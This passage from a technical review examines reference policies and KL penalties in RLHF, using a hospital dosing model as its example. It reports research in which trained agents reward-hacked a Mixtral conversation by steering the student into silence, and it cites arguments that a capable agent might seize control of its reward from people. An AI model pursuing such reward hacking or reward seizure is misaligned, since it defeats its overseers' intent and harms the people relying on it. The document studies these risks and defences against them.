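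Switching from KL to total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people. A KL limit at least rules out anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

### An experiment with Mixtral

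Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the pretrained-only version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

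They began with the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a strategy with high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent that strategy also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

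The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so many silent exchanges earn a higher total than a few cheerful ones. With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so the agent needed little further divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. With 10 nats, the agent could not guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of its budget trying to get them.

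GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Trainers who monitor only the average divergence per token would miss this.

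These results support the claim that a policy can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour with a roughly one-off increase in KL divergence. Ten nats is enough to single out something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers stay silent that often. Their estimate is less certain, because they did not count how often silence occurs, and web text contains many blank templates and broken transcripts.

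The experiment also leaves much of the theorem untested. Silence is simple in its own right, whereas the behaviour in the proof is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. No agent waited for an unprecedented event, and no run varied the amount of data the reference was trained on. Every run used the same reference, so the experiment can't show whether a model adapted to teaching would have made silence harder to reach.

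### How far the result carries over to real training

No trained network performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization as a representation of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so a problem that appears there may get worse as models improve. Current networks can also fail in the opposite way, by being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. But the theorem shows that good calibration isn't enough, because the ideal imitator is rightly unsure what people would do in a situation it has never seen, and the agent exploits that uncertainty.

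The bound in the theorem may also be large. If the search procedure and the descriptions took 100 bytes of code, Δ would be 800 bits and the bound about 555 nats, far more than the agents in the experiment were allowed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a harmful policy is within reach at the scale of one conversation. The Mixtral agents found one close to the reference because language models readily continue a repeated pattern.

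A budget over a whole lifetime also departs from practice, where trainers usually apply the penalty to each response. A chat model that starts every conversation afresh incurs the penalty for switching each time. Suppose the hospital's model answers one question for a reward of at most 1. At β = 0.1, a switch that uses 20 nats carries a penalty of 2 points, which is more than the answer can earn. If the same model works through a patient's records in 50 steps and can earn a point at each, the switch can gain far more than the 2 points it loses. The loophole therefore matters much more for long agentic tasks than for single answers.

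The theorem also concerns reward, and it implies harm only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier arguments that a sufficiently capable agent could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of it from people. A model that answers dosing questions has no such opportunity, so the hospital's concern is whether the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to fine-tune the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic model they did better without it. If the hospital could make its reward model reliably cautious, it would depend less on the reference, though recognizing unfamiliar answers is hard for a reward model too.

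### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference, based on the pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks its models of the people it imitates by weight, which reflects how well the evidence supports each model. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and an α of 0.1, it keeps the first three. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns to it, and asks a person with the leftover probability.

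Suppose the three remaining models disagree about what a pharmacist would do with a new drug:

| | Halve the dose | Withhold the drug | Give the full dose | Ask a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model C | 50% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

A plain average of the three models would give the full dose a probability of 10%, so a policy that always answered with the full dose would have a divergence of 2.3 nats from that average. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator would be infinite.

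If the imitator keeps the true model of the people, the minimum can never exceed the people's probability for any action. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people, which was not guaranteed in the coin example. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the true model's starting weight. For a starting weight of one in a million and a 1% chance of failure, α must be below one in 100 million.

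That requires the true model to be in the collection, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. They also have no general method for estimating its starting weight, which the trainers need to choose α. If α is too high, the imitator may discard the true model. If it is too low, many doubtful models stay in the set, and because any of them can block an action, the imitator asks for help more often.

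Their bound on the cost in queries is finite but weak. Over infinite time, the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's starting weight. Queries must therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. A query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and still produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

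Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also simulated an employee who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of this employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, which is about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, and no client left. With equal starting weights, the formula would allow a sum above 10⁵⁰ for this case, so the hospital can't use it to decide how many pharmacists to keep on call. The formula also applies to an imitator acting alone, whereas a policy trained for reward might steer into exactly the situations where the models disagree.

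Later work on asking for help suggests that some such assumptions are unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either query its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe, unless the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee that the agent earns nearly as much reward as its mentor while its rate of queries falls towards zero, provided that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. That condition may well fail for a general chat model in renal dosing, where two patients with nearly identical notes can need very different doses.

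### Approximations and replies

Nobody can compute the ideal pessimistic imitator, because it considers every possible program. Restricting it to programs that run in linear time makes it computable in principle, but far too slow to use. Cohen and colleagues had no way to test the proposal on a language model. They suggest that a small ensemble of models might replace the full set, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the ensemble may leave out the one model that would have blocked the mistake.

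*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method for preference training, called PEPO. It splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a lightweight DPO policy on each. It then samples each answer in proportion to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, after a scaling correction. PEPO consistently outperformed DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. The proof covers only finite sets of prompts and answers, and it concerns overfitting to the preferences, not resemblance to trusted people.

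PEPO also has no step for requesting help. Instead, it rescales the minimum so that the probabilities add up to 1, which in the dosing example would raise "halve the dose" from 50% to 71%, above the probabilities models B and C give it. An answer with a minimum of zero stays at zero, but Cohen and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds. Disagreement can still be detected from how long an answer takes, because Barla and colleagues generate answers by proposing candidates and rejecting some, which is slower when the policies share few likely answers. The hospital could use such delays as a signal to call a pharmacist.

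Consensus sampling, described in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), can decline to answer. One of several models proposes an answer, and the procedure is more likely to accept it if even the models that find it least probable give it a reasonable probability. After R failed attempts, the procedure abstains. The user chooses a number s, and the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the protection weakens sharply if an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes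 excluding models that look unsafe on a given task.

A different objection is that imitation is the wrong standard. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* said the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can judge results even where they can't demonstrate a method, and might rightly reward a cure for malaria reached by steps no person would have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this and list the limit on superhuman performance among the drawbacks of their approach. That limit matters less to the hospital, which wants a model that matches its senior pharmacists.

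Some of the same researchers have since proposed using a separate check, rather than the reference policy, to provide caution. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, would block a proposed action if a plausible theory predicts too great a risk of harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a similar check to a system trained only to predict, with no reward for the consequences of its predictions.

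Any method that requires several models to agree has trouble with long answers. If disagreement among the plausible models gives a pessimistic imitator a 1% chance of asking for help at each word, it finishes a 100-word answer without asking only 37% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with output length, but they expect much more agreement on tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. The hospital would do better to require agreement on the drug, dose and interval than on every word of the explanation.

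## Language-model experiments that compare base, adapted and stronger references

The proofs in the last two sections assume perfect optimization or an ideal imitator. Ordinary training has neither, so trainers also need experiments that compare different models as the reference. The cleanest experiments start every run from the same initial policy and change only the reference. Many others adapt a model and use the adapted copy as both the initial policy and the reference. The hospital can use these to decide whether to adapt its model before preference training, but not to determine whether the adapted copy helps as a reference or only as a better starting point. Cha and Cho see the same gap in earlier work on repeated rounds of alignment, which found that a stronger anchor leads to a better final policy but didn't isolate the reason.

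The main experiments from 2024 used open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models. Their scores are outdated, and even the patterns in them may not hold for much larger models.

### Adapting the model before DPO or PPO

Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-13B, a coding model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. Some runs used the pretrained-only model, and others an SFT version whose output was closer to the preference data. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of five generated programs passed the tests.

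| Model used | Before preference training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | about 8.5% | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | about 12.7% | 12.8% | 15.1% |

The "before" figures are averages of Xu and colleagues' scores at three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of test problems at each level. The pretrained model had a few worked examples in its prompt for that measurement.

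DPO scored 0.24% without adaptation and 12.8% with it. The SFT model could already solve about 12.7% of the problems, so DPO added almost nothing to it, and adaptation mostly prevented DPO from badly damaging the model. Xu and colleagues elsewhere give 12.0% for DPO at the same β, which would mean that DPO made the SFT model slightly worse. PPO improved both versions, and even the pretrained-only model ended up scoring higher than the SFT model.

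The reference could hardly constrain PPO in this experiment. A program that passed every test earned 10 points and β was 0.1, so the penalty would cancel the reward only if the reference gave the program a probability below about one in 10⁴³. The small difference between the two PPO runs therefore probably comes from the starting point. The SFT model wrote correct programs more often, which gave PPO more successes to learn from.

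Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SafeRLHF, a set of preferences about the safety and helpfulness of answers. They started with a Llama-2-7B model that had undergone SFT on general instructions, and made an adapted copy with further SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF. They call the general version "the base and reference model", so these runs changed the starting model and the reference together. Two scoring models not used in training rated the answers. Helpfulness is relative to a published SafeRLHF model, and higher is better.

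| Model used | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 55.4% | 99.5% | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| General SFT, then SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | 99.6% | −1.62 | 4.47 |

Adaptation raised helpfulness by 2.8 points for PPO and 2.6 for DPO. It mattered for safety only with DPO, but PPO had almost no room to improve on its safety score of 99.5%.

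DPO still depends more on adaptation overall because it learns from a fixed set of answers. If the model would almost never write anything like them, training adjusts the relative probability of two unlikely texts and has little control over what the model writes instead. SFT on answers from the same source makes the model's output resemble the pairs, so DPO then compares texts the model is likely to write. PPO scores whatever the model currently writes, so it can correct the model's mistakes from almost any starting point, as long as some answers earn a reward. Consistent with this explanation, one round of DPO on answers sampled from the adapted model and labelled by a reward model brought the safety rate to 86.7%.

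The quality of the pairs mattered at least as much as adaptation. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, the adapted DPO model's safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8%, and its helpfulness rose to 2.46. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe then raised safety to 95.8% but cut helpfulness to −2.86. Pairs in which both doses are dangerous train the model to prefer one dangerous dose to another, so the hospital should look for them before it spends much time on the choice of reference.

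### Moving to a domain without preference labels

Newer work has tested adaptation with more methods and more recent models. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They had human-written news summaries, which they could use for SFT, but all their preference pairs came from Reddit. In nearly every run, the SFT model was both the initial policy and the reference.

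Karouzos and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplies the missing preferences. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write new summaries of the news articles and marked each one as better than the human-written summary of the same article. They used this data for SFT and then for preference training.

The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the trained model's news summary to the human-written one. The first row has two DPO results because one run followed SFT on Reddit summaries and the other started from the pretrained-only model.

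| Material for SFT | Llama, DPO | Llama, PPO | OLMo, DPO | OLMo, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 38.3% and 58.1% | 59.7% | 40.1% and 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Reddit and news | 68.5% | 58.1% | 66.9% | 42.9% |
| News only | 56.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% | 43.0% |
| Larger model's news summaries | 78.5% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, adaptation strongly affects DPO's results but mostly doesn't affect PPO's. This is hardly an advantage for PPO here, because its results were poor. OLMo won 39.1% of its comparisons before any training, and PPO with Reddit preferences barely improved on that, whichever SFT model it started from. DPO with a suitably adapted model did far better. DPO also used a β of 0.1 and PPO a β of 0.01, so PPO's penalty gave its reference less influence to begin with.

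For DPO, SFT on both Reddit and news worked better than SFT on news alone, even though the test was on news. The preference pairs came from Reddit, and a model trained only on news summaries was poorly prepared for them. Karouzos and colleagues confirmed this with Llama by adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries between news SFT and DPO, which raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.6% on news and from 67.8% to 91.9% on Reddit. A reference for DPO apparently needs training on the kind of text in the pairs as well as on the domain where people will use the model. The hospital's pairs are about dosing, so one round of adaptation could cover both, unless a model with a very different style wrote the answers in the pairs.

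The order of SFT also mattered. Training on news and then Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave only 35.2%, which is odd because SFT on news alone reached 54.9%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late adaptation to news damaged the summarizing skill the model had learned on Reddit.

Pseudo-labelling had the best scores, but the test favoured it. Its training pairs always ranked the larger model's summary above the human one, and the test measured whether the trained model's summary beat a human one. SFT on the larger model's summaries, with no preference training, reached 83.4% with Llama, and adding DPO lowered this to 78.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the larger model. The imitation also needed little data, since using only a tenth of the synthetic examples changed the news scores of SFT, DPO and two related methods by less than 1.5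 points. A model can learn a newspaper's house style from a small sample, but there's no reason to expect it to learn pharmacology that way.

Pseudo-labelling also made the output far more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 articles from the Llama models and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The score was 0.30 after SFT on Reddit and news, and 0.06 to 0.07 after pseudo-labelling with DPO and similar methods. The wording also became less varied. They recommend pseudo-labelling for constrained, high-stakes tasks because it is reliable, and the hospital seems to fit that description. However, a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will also consistently repeat its teacher's mistakes, and they warn that it may copy a domain's style without its facts.

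A second test moved from questions on a Reddit forum for engineers to questions on one for cooks. Llama-3.1-8B won 61.4% of its comparisons on cooking questions before any further training. DPO runs that used no cooking data won about 61% to 62%, and those that included it in SFT won 58.8% to 64.7%. Adaptation can't help much when the model already does well, as it did here. On news, the same model started at 16.0%. Before adapting the model, the hospital could check whether its own case is closer to cooking or to news by having pharmacists mark the general model's answers to a few hundred dosing questions.

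Leaving that marking to another language model would be unwise. When asked a question from the cooking forum about why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained only on the engineers' forum described fat, smoke and fire hazards. A cook would have talked about gravy, but Karouzos and colleagues found that the language-model judge tended to reward such answers for their logical structure. A judge might also pass a wrong dose if its justification were well organized.

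### Which SFT checkpoint to use

SFT produces a series of checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Trainers usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to held-out example answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that the checkpoint chosen this way is often a poor one for preference training. SFT trains a model to imitate good answers, which does not ensure that it can tell good answers from bad, as preference training requires.

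Suppose one checkpoint gives the pharmacists' preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected answer 3%, while another gives them 1.5% and 0.5%. The first has the lower validation loss because it makes the preferred answer more likely, but only the second ranks the pair correctly. Validation loss doesn't measure the ranking because it is calculated without the rejected answer.

Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a metric that estimates how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preferences and requires no training. They tested it on the recipe for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Choosing the checkpoint this way raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 67.6% relative to their baselines, which would turn a win rate of 15% into about 25%. The chosen checkpoint was both the initial policy and the reference, so some of the gain may have come from a better starting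 point.

A cruder check is to count how many held-out pairs each checkpoint ranks correctly. This may not separate the checkpoints well, because Chen and colleagues found low ranking accuracy in nearly all the references they tested, many of which had probably been trained on the preferred answers. The size of the margins could be more informative.

A checkpoint's test score before reinforcement learning can also be a poor guide to its score afterwards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* gave two coding models 1 to 5.8 passes of SFT, then trained the checkpoints with GRPO. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so it learns little when the answers are nearly identical. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the best result after reinforcement learning fell steadily with longer SFT, from 80.6% of problems solved within ten attempts to 48.1%. Checkpoints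 that finished higher tended to have had lower first-attempt scores and more varied output before reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B didn't show this reversal. It improved from every checkpoint, and the results from different checkpoints ended up closer together. So long SFT isn't always harmful, but the hospital should keep some early checkpoints and measure how varied their answers are. The concern is greater with only several hundred written answers, because even a short run can go through a set that small many times.

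### Changing only the reference

Liu and colleagues varied the reference while keeping the initial policy fixed. They trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three references in turn for each model: its own SFT version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (Mistral-v0.2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The scores are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4, with the best of the tested β values in brackets.

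| Model trained | Before DPO | Own SFT version as reference | Mistral-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 20.25 (β = 1) | 15.37 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 (β = 0.02) | 7.85 (β = 1) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

Both outside models, Mistral-v0.2 (which scores 20.55) and Llama-3-70B (34.40), were stronger than the models being trained, but each helped one of those models and held back the other.

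Of the two improvements, only Mistral-7B's is large enough to take seriously. The benchmark has 804 prompts, which implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 points for a score near 20 and 1.1 for a score near 10. Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance, especially since Liu and colleagues picked the best β using the same benchmark. Mistral-7B gained 4 points, and with Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, four of the five β values gave a higher score than its best result from the ordinary setup.

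The best β was 50 to 100 times higher when the stronger reference suited the model. A model has to move away from its own SFT version to improve, so a weak penalty works best with that reference. A stronger penalty works better with a good reference because it keeps the model close to it. Trainers who change the reference therefore need to retune β before comparing results. With Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, the model would have beaten the one trained with the ordinary reference by only 0.9 points at β = 0.01, while the difference was 5.6 points at β = 0.1.

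The ordinary reference was still better than none. In one test on Mistral-7B, Liu and colleagues deleted the reference from the DPO loss. They show that this is equivalent to rewarding randomness in the output, or to using a reference that gives every possible text the same probability. In another test, they used the SFT model's probability for the answer without the question as the reference. Each version had its own best β.

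| Reference in the loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.84 |
| SFT model, without the question | 13.63 |
| SFT model, with the question (ordinary DPO) | 16.25 |

The SFT model misranked more than half of the validation pairs but was still the most useful of the three. Without a reference, the model wrote answers about twice as long as DPO's. DPO also outscored ORPO, which replaces the reference with an SFT term and scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. An earlier DPO model had scored only 13.42, but it was trained with β set to 0.1, so some of the reported advantage of methods without a reference may have come from comparing them with badly tuned DPO.

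### Did the model just imitate its reference?

Mistral-7B finished at 20.25 with a reference that scores 20.55. The simplest explanation is that it learned to copy that reference.

The DPO loss makes this plausible at the β that worked best. The weight on a pair falls below 0.05 once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by about 300 at β = 0.01, by 3 at β = 1, and by 0.3 at β = 10. The log-probabilities of two long answers often differ by tens, so at the larger values DPO mainly raises the policy's margins, in the direction the preference labels give, until they match the reference's. Even at β = 10, where the labels could add very little of their own, Mistral-7B reached 18.74.

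Imitation doesn't explain all the results. Llama-3-70B would have been a far better model to imitate, yet Mistral-7B did worse with it as the reference than with its own SFT version. Matching a reference's margins on a fixed set of pairs is also different from learning to write like it. A fair test would train Mistral-7B directly on answers from Mistral-v0.2, without preference labels, and check whether it still reached about 20. Liu and colleagues did not include this test in their comparison.

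Other work uses the reference as a model to imitate. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) proposes a version of DPO that trains only on selected words in each answer and uses the reference to help select them. The paper recommends using a larger model as the reference, or one of the same size already trained with DPO on the same data, and describes the reference as a source of "knowledge distillation".

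For the hospital, copying a model that is good at dosing would be acceptable. But the method needs the outside model's probabilities for each answer in the pairs, which many commercial services don't provide. A large β would also pass on that model's errors where it disagreed with the pharmacists, because the training signal from pairs it misranks fades before the new model learns to rank them correctly.

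### Does the reference have to be a relative?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. Mistral-7B and Mistral-v0.2 were built from the same base model. Tulu-2-7B was built from Llama 2, the generation before Llama 3. All four results with outside references fit the idea that a reference helps when it is related to the model being trained and hurts when it is not.

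However, four results from two trained models are weak evidence. If family made no difference, both models would still do better with the related reference one time in four by chance. The Llama pair is also a loose match, because Llama-3-70B has ten times as many parameters as Tulu-2-7B and splits text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues took this pair's success as evidence that a shared vocabulary isn't necessary, but chance could explain its gain of 0.7 points.

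There is better evidence that a mismatched reference can do damage. With Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, Tulu's output degenerated at three of the five β values, and at the other two Tulu scored lower than before DPO. The reference's own score would not have predicted this, since it was more than twice Tulu's.

An earlier comparison in *sDPO* (2024) supports the same conclusion but explains it differently. The paper trained two SFT models derived from Mistral-7B and tried three references: the SFT model itself, SOLAR-0-70B, and a 7-billion-parameter Intel model already trained with DPO. Intel's model gave the best results, ahead of the much larger SOLAR. *sDPO* concludes that a reference should already be aligned with people's preferences. But Intel's model also descends from Mistral-7B, while SOLAR-0-70B descends from Llama 2, so sharing a base model with the SFT models would explain the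 result equally well. Testing an aligned model from another family would have helped separate the two explanations.

No established method measures compatibility in advance. Liu and colleagues consider KL divergence between the two models but note that estimates from samples vary too much. The hospital could run short trials with each candidate reference at several values of β and have pharmacists grade the answers. If it lacks the budget for that, using an outside reference is risky even when the outside model is excellent at dosing.

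### Building a stronger reference from the same model

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, avoid the compatibility problem by using a version of the same model already trained on the preference pairs as the reference. They first train the SFT model on the pairs in the usual way. Then they return to the original SFT model and train it on the same pairs, with the model from the first run as the reference.

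They tested this on Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, after searching extensively for good settings for every method. The second run improved on the first by an average of 2.5 points in length-adjusted win rate, and by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, another test of general instruction-following. It used no outside model or new data, and it started afresh, so the gain didn't come from training the same weights for longer. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' table that changing the reference can help by itself, although the second run roughly doubles the training.

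Pan and colleagues explain the gain by the weight that each pair receives. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of one half. With a guide as the reference, the starting weight depends on how much the first run changed the pair's margin. If β is 0.1, a pair whose margin rose by 20 starts with a weight of 0.88, one whose margin did not change starts at 0.50, and one whose margin fell by 20 starts at 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model was able to learn in the first run and gives less weight to those that conflict with the rest.

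Liu and colleagues had tried the same thing with Mistral-7B, with weaker results. The guide scored 16.24, and the retrained model scored 16.75 at β = 1 but less than the guide at the other four settings. The half-point gain is well within the noise. Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rate as well as β, which may account for some of the difference.

Pre-DPO's explanation is hard to reconcile with HyPO, which changes the DPO loss to put extra weight on pairs the reference misranks. Pre-DPO instead puts extra weight on pairs the model finds easy, yet both methods beat ordinary DPO on general instructions. They may be dealing with different pairs, since a reference can misrank an easy pair before training because one answer is longer, and the guide will have largely corrected that mistake.

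In an unfamiliar domain, the difficult pairs may be the valuable ones. A pharmacist's label can conflict with the rest of the data because the pharmacist made a mistake, or because the drug is an exception to the usual rule about kidney failure. Pre-DPO would give both kinds of pair a low weight if the first run failed to learn them. But the first run also produces a list of these pairs, and the hospital could ask a second pharmacist to review them before the next run.

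## Reinforcement-learning experiments in robot control and molecule design

Swapping one language model for another changes the reference's coverage, ranking and confidence at once. In robot control, researchers can change a reference's confidence without changing the actions it recommends. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) did this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* and found that confidence alone could determine whether training worked.

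In one of their tasks, a simulated five-fingered hand has to unlatch a door and pull it open. The hand earns a reward only when it succeeds, and random movements would almost never succeed. The trainers therefore start with 25 successful demonstrations of 200 steps each and fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each state. This cloned policy becomes the reference while the hand learns by trial and error. The hospital does much the same when it fine-tunes a model on a few hundred answers from pharmacists and uses the result as the reference.

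### How a cloned reference becomes overconfident

A language model picks each word from a fixed list, but a robot's action is a set of numbers, such as how far to bend each joint. For each number, the reference supplies a bell curve, or Gaussian. The curve's mean is the recommended action, and its variance measures how much departure from that action the reference treats as normal. If the policy has mean m and variance s², the penalty for one such number, before multiplying by β, is

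KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(s_ref / s) + [ s² + (m − m_ref)² ] / (2 s_ref²) − ½

The reference's variance is in the denominator, so the smaller it is, the larger the penalty for a given gap between the two means. The table shows the effect of a gap of 0.5. The last column gives the gradient that pulls an action back towards the reference's mean when the action is 0.5 away from it.

| Reference's variance | Penalty from the gap | Pull towards the reference |
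|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 500 |

A narrow reference also penalizes exploration. Even if the policy and the reference have the same mean, the divergence is about 47 when the policy's variance is 0.1 and the reference's is 0.001.

High confidence is reasonable in states like those in the demonstrations, but Rudner and colleagues found that neural networks trained in the usual way, by maximizing the probability of the demonstrated actions, were most confident in other states, where their recommended actions were little more than guesses. The variance was small along the demonstrated paths and fell almost to zero away from them, and it kept falling there as training went on. The training objective depends only on the demonstrated states. Narrowing the curve raises the score wherever the demonstrator acted consistently, and nothing in the objective keeps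 the curve wide elsewhere.

Lowering β doesn't solve this. Dividing it by 100 would bring the penalty of 125 back to 1.25, but it would also weaken the penalty 100-fold near the demonstrations, where the reference is worth following.

### Changing only the confidence

Rudner and colleagues first tested this on simulated walking and running. They gave the reference a fixed mean that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew enormously, and the policy learned slowly or not at all. At even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

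A second experiment, on the door task, shows that how confidence varies across states matters as well as its overall level. In any given state, all the references had the same mean action; they differed only in how their variance changed from state to state. Some variances came from neural networks, including ensembles and networks with random dropout, two common ways to estimate uncertainty. Another came from a Gaussian process, which predicts the action in a new state from similar demonstrated states. Where there are no similar states, its variance returns to a wide default.

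The trained hand opened the door nearly every time with the Gaussian-process variance, but at most 20% of the time with the neural-network variances, and with those it eventually got worse. The mean action shared by all the references succeeds about 80% of the time without further training, so training with the overconfident references produced policies much worse than the mean action itself. Copying the reference too closely can't explain a result that far below 80%, and unstable updates are a more likely cause.

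Several simple remedies also failed:

- A floor on the variance prevents the penalty from exploding, but the neural-network references in the door experiment already had a floor of about 0.01. A floor still leaves the reference as confident in unfamiliar states as it is near the demonstrations, or more so.
- Rewarding the cloned policy for randomness raised its variance, but the variance was still highest near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, apart from scattered patches.
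- Penalizing large network weights did not correct the pattern either, and too strong a penalty made the network fit the demonstrations badly.
- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its pull grows more slowly as it narrows. It gave a slight improvement over training with no demonstrations on one walking task, but the hand learned nothing useful with it.

The full method with a Gaussian-process reference reached a stable 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 steps of practice, while the previous best method needed about four times as many. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15.

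The evidence against neural-network references is weaker on that running task. With all 15 demonstrations, references based on ensembles and dropout also did well, though the Gaussian process did best. The comparison that isolates the effect of the variance pattern covers only the door task, so it shows that the problem can ruin training but not how often it does.

### Freedom to learn or restraint

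A reference policy that was uncertain in new situations helped the robot hand. Cohen and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that the same uncertainty lets a policy pursue reward in new situations with little increase in KL divergence. The two results are consistent because in both cases an uncertain reference restrains the policy only weakly.

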